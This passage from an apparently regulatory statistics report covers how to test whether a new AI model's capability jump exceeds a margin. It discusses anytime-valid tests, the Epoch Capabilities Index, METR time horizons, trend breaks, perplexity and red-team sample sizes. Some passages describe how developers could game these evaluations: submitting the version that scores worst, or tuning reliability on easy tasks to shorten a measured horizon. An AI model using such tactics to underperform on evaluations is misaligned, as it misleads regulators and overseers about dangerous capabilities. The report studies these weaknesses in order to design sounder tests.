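Sometimes nobody can plan the checks in advance. An anytime-valid test controls the error rate even if the developer checks the results after every question and stops at any point. Many such tests use e-values, which measure evidence against a null hypothesis as the winnings from a series of bets.

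Suppose the null hypothesis is that the new model is at least 5 points better than the reference model. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit and bets everything on each question in turn. After each question, the gambler's money changes as follows:

- If only the new model is right, multiply by 0.81.
- If both models are right or both are wrong, multiply by 1.01.
- If only the reference model is right, multiply by 1.21.

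These multipliers make the bet fair if the new model is exactly 5 points better. For example, if it alone is right on 12% of questions and the reference model alone on 7%, the average multiplier is:

0.12 × 0.81 + 0.81 × 1.01 + 0.07 × 1.21 = 1.00

If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The new model passes if the total reaches 20 at any point, and the error rate stays at or below 5% however often the developer checks the total.

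In the 500-question example, the new model alone was right 55 times, the reference model alone 40 times, and they had the same result 405 times:

0.81^55 × 1.01^405 × 1.21^40 = 1.07

The gambler has barely made a profit, so there is almost no evidence that the gain is below 5 points. If each model had been the only one right 47 times, the gambler's total would have been about 22, and the new model would have passed.

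Because this test allows stopping at any time, an unchanged model needs roughly 700 questions for an 80% chance of passing it, compared with 470 for a single planned test. But e-values are easy to combine by multiplying them. If one evaluator's questions give an e-value of 6 and a second evaluator's new questions give 4, the combined e-value is 24, which is enough to pass even if the second evaluator decided to continue only after seeing the first result.

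### Reusing the questions

These methods assume that nobody has used the test questions to choose or adjust the model. Testing many models on the same questions does little harm unless developers see the scores and change their models in response.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 features and a label unrelated to those features. They then built a classifier from 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets. Its true accuracy could only be 50%, but it scored over 63% on the reused test set.

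The reusable holdout reveals as little as possible about the test set. For each query, an algorithm compares the training score with the test score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with some random noise added. It stops answering after it has done the latter a fixed number of times. Until then, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth, even if the analyst chose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The algorithm can answer an enormous number of queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting. A regulator could apply this method to AI models by publishing some of the questions for practice and keeping similar ones secret.

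*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. A participant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set amount. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the previous best. This defeats an attack in which a participant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above average and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combined guess scores much better than chance, although it is no better than chance on new data.

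The Ladder guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate. For n questions and k submissions, the error is at most of the order of:

(log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, k, so the Ladder limits error far better when there are many submissions. Its guarantee is still too weak for a 5-point margin. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives an error bound of 28 points for 100 submissions and 500 questions, and lowering the bound to 5 points takes about 130,000 questions. These bounds describe the worst case. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the top of the ranking hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred.

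Unlike a competitor, a developer seeking an exemption benefits from a low score. It could test many versions and submit the one that happened to do worst on the regulator's questions. The Ladder can guard against this only if it tracks the lowest score instead of the highest and the regulator counts all of a developer's versions together. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. For most decisions, a regulator would do better to use about 500 new questions, keep them secret and tell the developer only whether the model passed.

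## Measuring a jump on a common scale or against a trend

Every test described so far needs results from both models on the same or similar questions. These results become hard to get over several years because developers withdraw old models and the next generation of models often saturates benchmarks that were hard for the previous one. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

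A common scale avoids this problem by giving every model one number, whichever tests it took. The best-known scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both also let analysts compare a new model with the trend in earlier models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index is based on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The formula for a model's expected score is:

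expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of abstract visual puzzles. The last two rows of the table are this report's own example and apply the formula to higher scores.

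| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

A rise in ECI from 145 to 150 adds 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. A rise from 165 to 170 adds 5 points on WeirdML and only 1 on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI is nearly saturated at that level. A margin of 5 percentage points therefore represents a different gain in capability on each benchmark. Near the middle of each benchmark's curve, it corresponds to about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI.

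Two models that share no benchmark can be compared through a third model that took both of their tests. In an invented example, an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new one scores 50% on a hard test, and the linking model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the linking model's scores put their difficulties 20 ECI points apart, so the new model is 20 points ahead of the old one. But if the linking model's true score on the hard test were 32%, the lead would be 17.5 points. Testing the old and new models on more questions would not correct this error.

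The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. A regulator worried about hacking would learn more from Epoch AI's separate index for cyber abilities, which uses some benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

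### What a margin in index points would mean

According to Epoch AI, the ECI is linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Five points is therefore a convenient margin for illustration, but there is no evidence that a gain of this size is harmless.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, so a small step on a benchmark can be a large gain in capability. If he is right, a 5-point margin could be too strict at one level and too loose at another. The risk anchor reduces this problem because it ties the margin to a dangerous level and requires only that higher scores go with greater danger.

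A high score does not show what a model can do at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Intervals and differences between models

Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of the index in November 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents it as giving better-justified uncertainty and allowing direct comparisons between models. The method combines wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty with the benchmark scores to produce a probability distribution for each model's capability. The published score is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. If the formula and priors are right, the interval has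 a 90% probability of containing the model's capability, an interpretation that doesn't apply to an ordinary confidence interval.

The units of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed, not because their ability is known exactly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors and tends to be wider for models further from them. In data from September 1, 2026, which Epoch AI calculated with the earlier method but the same anchors, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 with an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 with an interval 6.4 points wide.

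If GPT-5 is the reference model, a new model's interval already describes the difference between them. For any other reference model, the analyst has to calculate the difference separately, because the two scores share some of their errors. If the scale is stretched too far above GPT-5, for example, both scores will be too high.

The Bayesian method produces thousands of sets of plausible scores, each with one score for every model. Suppose three of these sets give a new model 160, 164 and 166 points and the reference model 159, 163 and 164. The new model's score varies by 6 points and the reference model's by 5, but the difference between them is always 1 or 2. An analyst should therefore subtract the scores within each set and then find the interval for the differences. The share of sets in which the difference exceeds the margin is the probability of a material jump. A regulator can use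 this probability to weigh the consequences of each decision.

This effect can change the verdict. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), so the intervals overlap almost completely. The table, an example constructed for this report, converts these intervals to standard errors and assumes two different correlations between the errors.

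| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the lead | 90% interval for the lead | Non-exceedance with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 points | −3.6 to 5.1 | Fail |
| 0.8 | 1.2 points | −1.2 to 2.7 | Pass |

The analyst could not say which model is better in either case. But with correlated errors, the analyst could rule out a 5-point lead for Fable 5, a conclusion no one could draw from the overlapping intervals.

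Claude Fable 5.2 had a much wider lead in November 2026. That month's *Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave it a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader. If each score had a standard error of 2 points and the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the 90% interval for the lead would be 2.9 to 7.1 points. Fable 5.2 would then be detectably better, but an analyst who set the margin for a material improvement at 5 points could not say whether it was materially better.

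A regulator would usually compare Fable 5.2 with an earlier Anthropic model. Both scores should come from the same calculation, which the regulator should archive, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and scores can move when it adds results or changes its method. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the newsletter. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the 164 that Lee reports for Fable 5.1 from a Fable 5.2 score calculated separately.

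No finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9% when calculating its capabilities index (ECI). On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index for being sensitive to this choice. A rule based on the index would have to fix the replacement value in advance.

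### METR's time horizon

METR expresses ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than index points. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon is not how long the model itself works, which is often much less than the human time.

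For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures on about 230 tasks. If t is the length of the task, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve, then:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

A hypothetical model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. The curve is so shallow that small changes in the success rate move the horizon a lot. If the success rate on tasks of around 12 hours rose by 5 percentage points, the horizon would rise to about 17 hours.

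METR measures the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which creates many artificial datasets from the real one. Its tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, so the procedure has to allow for the grouping:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the original suite. Some families appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each family, and then attempts within each task.
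3. Fit the curve again and record the time horizon.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. The model also solved so many tasks that the remaining ones could barely distinguish it from a stronger model.

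Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals are not the best way to test this difference. An analyst with the task-by-task results could draw the same families for both models in each bootstrap sample and calculate the ratio of their horizons. This paired comparison would probably give a narrower interval.

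A non-exceedance test is nearly useless when the interval is as wide as Opus 4.6's, where the upper end of the 95% interval is 5.5 times the estimate. Suppose the margin is a doubling of the time horizon and the reference model's horizon is known exactly. A new model measured this imprecisely would pass only if its estimated horizon were below 36% (2 / 5.5) of the reference model's.

### How the analysis changes the horizon

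In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depended on reasonable choices by the analyst. The table shows how these choices affected the 50% time horizons of recent models.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, though anything from no change to 60% lower is plausible |
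| Count every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10–15% lower |
| Fix an earlier mistake in the fitting method | Up to 20% lower |

Most reasonable alternatives stayed inside the published intervals, but this reflects the width of those intervals more than the robustness of the estimates. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty.

The 40% drop came almost entirely from a handful of public tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. If they are, the drop shows how much a few tasks in a suite of 230 can affect the result.

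Depending on the curve chosen, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its performance improves. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. A developer seeking an exemption could therefore get a shorter horizon by making its model more reliable on easy tasks. Using the same steepness for every model should weaken this effect, and it also predicted results on unseen task families better than any other method METR tried.

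These choices also affect the measured gap between two models. The corrected fitting method lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so it reduced the apparent gain between them. As with the margin, a regulator should settle the curve, the tasks and the treatment of human times before anyone tests the new model.

### Longer tasks and unequal steps

By February 2026, METR was describing its expanded suite as nearly saturated, and none of the suite's tasks took a person more than 30 hours. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

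One way around this limit is to predict the horizon from an index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, found that Anthropic's own version of the index tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, and predicted a horizon of 40 hours for Mythos Preview. But METR had no tasks that long, so the prediction depends on the relationship holding beyond the range of the data.

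METR published a new suite in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update as evidence that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

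A new suite removes the old suite's ceiling, but its results are not directly comparable with the old results, as with the corrected version of Terminal-Bench. The evaluator has to run the reference model again on the new suite or use enough shared tasks to link the two suites.

For longer tasks, it is also unclear whether equal ratios represent equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so each doubling adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and allowed the relationship to be nonlinear.

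They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of one doubling would be very strict for a model in that range and looser for one beyond it.

For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match METR's, so the finding casts little doubt on recent horizons. It matters more for the future, because difficulty may not rise steadily among tasks that take a person weeks. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly, so a regulator could set the margin on that scale and use human time only to explain what the scores mean.

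Their analysis also shows why repeated attempts add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Of the sets of attempts by one model at one task, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

### Ahead of the last model or ahead of the trend

A new model can be much better than the reference model without departing from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, a model released six months after the reference model should score 7 points higher, which would exceed a 5-point margin even though progress was no faster than usual.

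To decide whether an old risk assessment still applies, a regulator needs to know how much the new model improves on the assessed one. The trend helps the regulator decide whether progress has accelerated, and so whether assessments should happen more often. Being on trend should never exempt a model, for the same reason that ordinary progress is a weak basis for a margin.

To judge whether one model is ahead of the trend, an analyst needs a prediction interval. This is wider than the confidence interval for the trend line because it covers not only the uncertainty about the line but also the errors in the scores and the scatter of individual models around the line. For a record-setting model released on November 12, 2026, Epoch AI's trend gave a central prediction of 168.0 and a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

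Claude Fable 5.2 came out three days before that date. Its score of 174 was 6 points above the line and almost exactly at the top of the interval. The prediction and the score come from different versions of the index, which weakens what would otherwise look like moderate evidence of an unusual jump. GPT-6 Astra's score differed by 3 points between Lee's analysis and the November newsletter. If Fable 5.2's score shifted by the same amount, it would be about 171 on the old scale, well inside the interval.

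One model above the interval would also be unsurprising in a long series. Epoch AI's trend includes 13 record-setting models. If each had a 5% chance of landing above its interval and the errors were independent, there would be a 49% chance of at least one doing so, even with no change in the pace of progress.

### Testing for a break in the trend

A test for a break compares one straight line fitted to all the scores with separate lines fitted before and after a possible break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

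The test is straightforward if the analyst chose the date of the break before seeing the scores. Trying every possible date and keeping the best one is another case of multiple testing. One correction is to simulate many series without a break, search each one in the same way, and count how often the best break looks at least as convincing as the one found in the actual scores.

Epoch AI's evidence for a break in 2024 is fairly strong because the break has a plausible cause and there are many models on each side of it. The trend on its index rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the index's method, estimates capability without using release dates or computing power, so the steeper trend is not built into the scores.

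The break may still not extend to all kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. It found none on a later version of WeirdML, but that test had little power because only about a year of data predated reasoning models. Epoch AI also notes that its method looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

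One new data point is rarely enough because it could reflect either a single jump or faster progress. The table, an example made for this report, compares a one-time gain of 6 points with a permanent doubling of the pace, from 14 to 28 points a year.

| Months after the change | Lead over the old trend after a one-off jump | Lead over the old trend if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 points | 6 points |
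| 10 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 15 | 6 points | 18 points |

After five months the two cases look the same. Only later models can separate them.

The new pace is also very uncertain at first. The scores of Epoch AI's 13 record-setting models scatter around its line with a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. With the same scatter, two models released two months apart would give a 90% interval of about ±16 points a year for the new pace. Four models, each released two months after the last, would narrow this to about ±5 points a year. These figures are optimistic because they leave out errors in the scale and assume that the analyst knows when the break happened.

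A regulator can't always wait that long. A single score far above the trend is a good reason to assess that model and look for an explanation, even if it is too early to conclude that progress has accelerated.

### Slopes and the automation of AI research

Developers and evaluators have begun to study the pace of progress for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists this as one use of its method. Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the organisation, that version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

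Comparing slopes has an advantage over using a margin in points because the units don't matter. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* says that in the first version of its chart, Anthropic accidentally gave the anchor score of 130 to a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. Such a mistake stretches or shifts the whole scale. Correcting it could change a 5-point margin, but a slope that was twice another would still be twice as large.

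A weak link between old and new benchmarks could cause a more serious error. Anthropic's internal tests and the public ones have few results in common. If Anthropic scored its newest models mostly on internal tests and the older ones mostly on public tests, an error in the link would shift all the newest models' scores together, which could look like a break in the trend. This is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic published the scores only as a chart.

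Even a real rise in the slope doesn't identify its cause. Developers might have bought more computing power, hired more researchers or found a better training method. The faster progress since 2024 began with reasoning models, and the scores alone can't show how much AI systems contributed to it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore used evidence from inside the company. Newsroom America summarises the result as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A doubling would meet the company's threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Outsiders can therefore weigh METR's judgement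 but can't recalculate the factor of two or put an interval around it.

### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that needs no exam questions. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from The Next Web (2026), reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick.

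During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training for most language models, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8:

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30 + 0.22) / 4 = 1.15

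perplexity = e^1.15 = 3.2

The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction.

The main strength of this measure is its precision, because every token supplies data and the score doesn't depend on a grader or on luck in generating answers. Suppose two models predict the same 10,000 documents, and the difference in their loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across documents. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.05 / √10,000 = 0.0005, so an average difference of 0.01, which changes perplexity by about 1%, would be 20 standard errors from zero.

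A fair comparison requires the same text and the same units. Suppose one model divides a text into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 2.0 per token, and another divides it into 800 tokens with a loss of 2.4 per token. The second model has a higher perplexity (11.0 versus 7.4) but predicts the whole text better, because its total loss is 1,920 rather than 2,000. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the text puts both models on the same scale. The text must also be kept secret to avoid contamination.

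A precise measure can still be invalid. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers often improve a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers or actions. They can also give it tools or more time to reason. None of these changes the loss recorded at the end of pretraining, so two products built on the same pretrained model would have the same score even if only one could carry out a cyberattack.

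Kaplan also warned that perplexity is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the only limit, because developers would shift their progress to the part of training it doesn't measure, but a weaker objection to using it as one trigger among several. A rule could require a new assessment after a clear fall in perplexity, even if the benchmarks were too noisy to show a gain, but it should not exempt a model because its perplexity was unchanged.

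## Near-zero success rates and small trials with people

The tasks that would worry a regulator most are often ones the reference model has never completed. If every attempt in a test fails, evaluators have no scores to place on a scale or compare with a trend, but they can still calculate how high the true success rate might be. They can also run trials to see whether a model helps people do hazardous work, though most of those trials have been small.

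### The limit after a run of failures

Suppose a reference model fails all 50 of its attempts at a certain kind of task. Its observed success rate is 0%, but its true rate could be higher. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

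| Failures in a row | Highest success rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of failures.

A model with a success rate at the 5.8% limit would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 50 attempts. Someone attacking a computer network can often see whether an attempt worked and try again, and with a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who needs weeks and scarce materials for each attempt gets far fewer chances. The success rate a test has to rule out therefore depends on the kind of harm.

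### Comparing two models that rarely succeed

Now suppose a new model succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts at similar tasks. If the models were equally good, the two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 100 attempts. Fisher's exact test calculates the chance that both would fall to the new model:

50/100 × 49/99 = 0.25

The table repeats the calculation for other results, always with no successes for the reference model.

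| New model's successes in 50 attempts | One-sided p-value | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 20% |

The new model needs five successes before an analyst can conclude at the 5% level that it is better. If its true success rate were 10% and the reference model could never succeed, it would reach five only 57% of the time. A developer could report "no significant difference" after two successes, although the new model's true success rate might be 12%. By contrast, a non-exceedance rule with a 5-point margin would not exempt the model even after 50 failures in a row.

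Even a single success proves that the new model can do the task, if an evaluator can reproduce it and has ruled out grading errors and leaked answers. Whatever the p-value, the new model is then no longer covered by a safety argument that relied on the reference model being unable to do the task. The exact test is needed only to show that the new model succeeds more often than the old one.

Showing that two models have different low success rates takes much more data than showing that one model's rate is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses tests in which evaluators try to get harmful output from a model. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 attempts without a harmful output, but distinguishing a model with a 1% rate from one with a 0.5% rate takes about 3,679 attempts per model. For rarer harms, a test with no harmful output does little to distinguish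 between such rates. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

Better tests can help more than extra attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output, on a test where the dangerous model produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts.

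### Repeated attempts at one task

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Evaluators often have only a few difficult tasks and run each several times, so the 50 attempts might be five at each of ten tasks. A model that lacks a skill needed for one task will probably fail it all five times, and METR's data show the same all-or-nothing pattern.

If attempts at the same task always have the same result, 50 failures on ten tasks provide only ten independent pieces of evidence about other tasks of that kind. The upper limit on the success rate is then 26% instead of 5.8%. When every attempt fails, there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation between attempts, so the data can't show which figure is closer to the truth. An evaluator has to estimate the correlation from other models or assume the worst case, in which attempts at the same task always have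 the same result.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can also make an improvement look better established than it is. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks five times. The new model succeeds in all five attempts at one task and fails every attempt at the other nine, while the reference model fails all 50 attempts. The p-value is 0.03 if each attempt counts as a separate observation, but 0.5 if each task does, because the comparison is then one success in ten against none in ten. The new model has almost certainly improved at that one task, but this is weak evidence that it has improved at such tasks in general.

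Repeated attempts are the right data if the regulator cares about one particular task, such as a realistic simulation of an attack on a power grid. Otherwise the evaluator needs more tasks.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn these limits into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They start from a safety threshold, p₀, the success rate that would cause concern. The null hypothesis is that the model's true rate is at least p₀. The evaluator can conclude that the capability is absent, meaning rarer than p₀, only by rejecting that hypothesis.

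With a threshold of 1% and a 5% significance level, a model passes with no successes in 299 attempts, at most one in 473 or at most two in 628. An acceptable model is most likely to fail the shortest test. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail the 299-attempt test 26% of the time and the 473-attempt test 8% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential version, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two success rates explain the results so far. In an example with rates of 0.1% and 1%, each failure multiplies the ratio in favor of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. If the evaluator stops when the ratio reaches 20, a model that never succeeds passes after 332 attempts, 30% fewer than in the fixed test that allows one success.

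For tests of several capabilities, they offer the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Simes correction. With five capabilities, Bonferroni raises the number of failures needed for each from 299 to 459. As with the every-benchmark rule, a regulator who grants an exemption only if all five capabilities are absent doesn't need this correction. It is useful if people will rely on each finding separately, for example by removing safeguards against hacking because the hacking test came back negative.

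Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Kaur similarly found that eight collections of safety tests were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Both results depend on the threshold, which developers seldom state. If a developer replied that it never meant to rule out a 1% rate, readers would need to know what rate it did mean to rule out.

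### Trials with people

A model that can't complete a hazardous project alone might still help a person do so. To measure this help, called uplift, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. The group without the model serves as the control, like the placebo group in a clinical trial.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group had access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone answered five research questions in writing, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had access to GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, access to the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the student-level participants.

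OpenAI ran a separate test for each of five measures, five questions and two groups of participants. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. But the company acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

The correction made a small trial much less able to detect a difference. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 combinations, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same power, which is very large for a study of human performance. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm. It still concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most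 a mild uplift", but a non-significant result can't establish that.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI had under-reported the risk. He said the study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that a single question needs no correction for multiple comparisons. His argument would be conclusive if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary outcome in advance, but the company listed accuracy as one of five measures without ranking them. However, OpenAI also described the study as a possible "tripwire" for further testing, and for that purpose a warning sign in the uncorrected results was reason enough to run a larger trial.

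### Novices in a laboratory

Written answers don't show whether people could do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks in a harmless stand-in for a workflow with dangerous uses. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

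In the group with language models, four people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without them. The one-sided p-value was 0.759. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If a regulator had set the margin for a material effect at a doubling of the completion rate, this result would not have ruled one out.

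Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, at which 75 people per group would give 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had planned for. At the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

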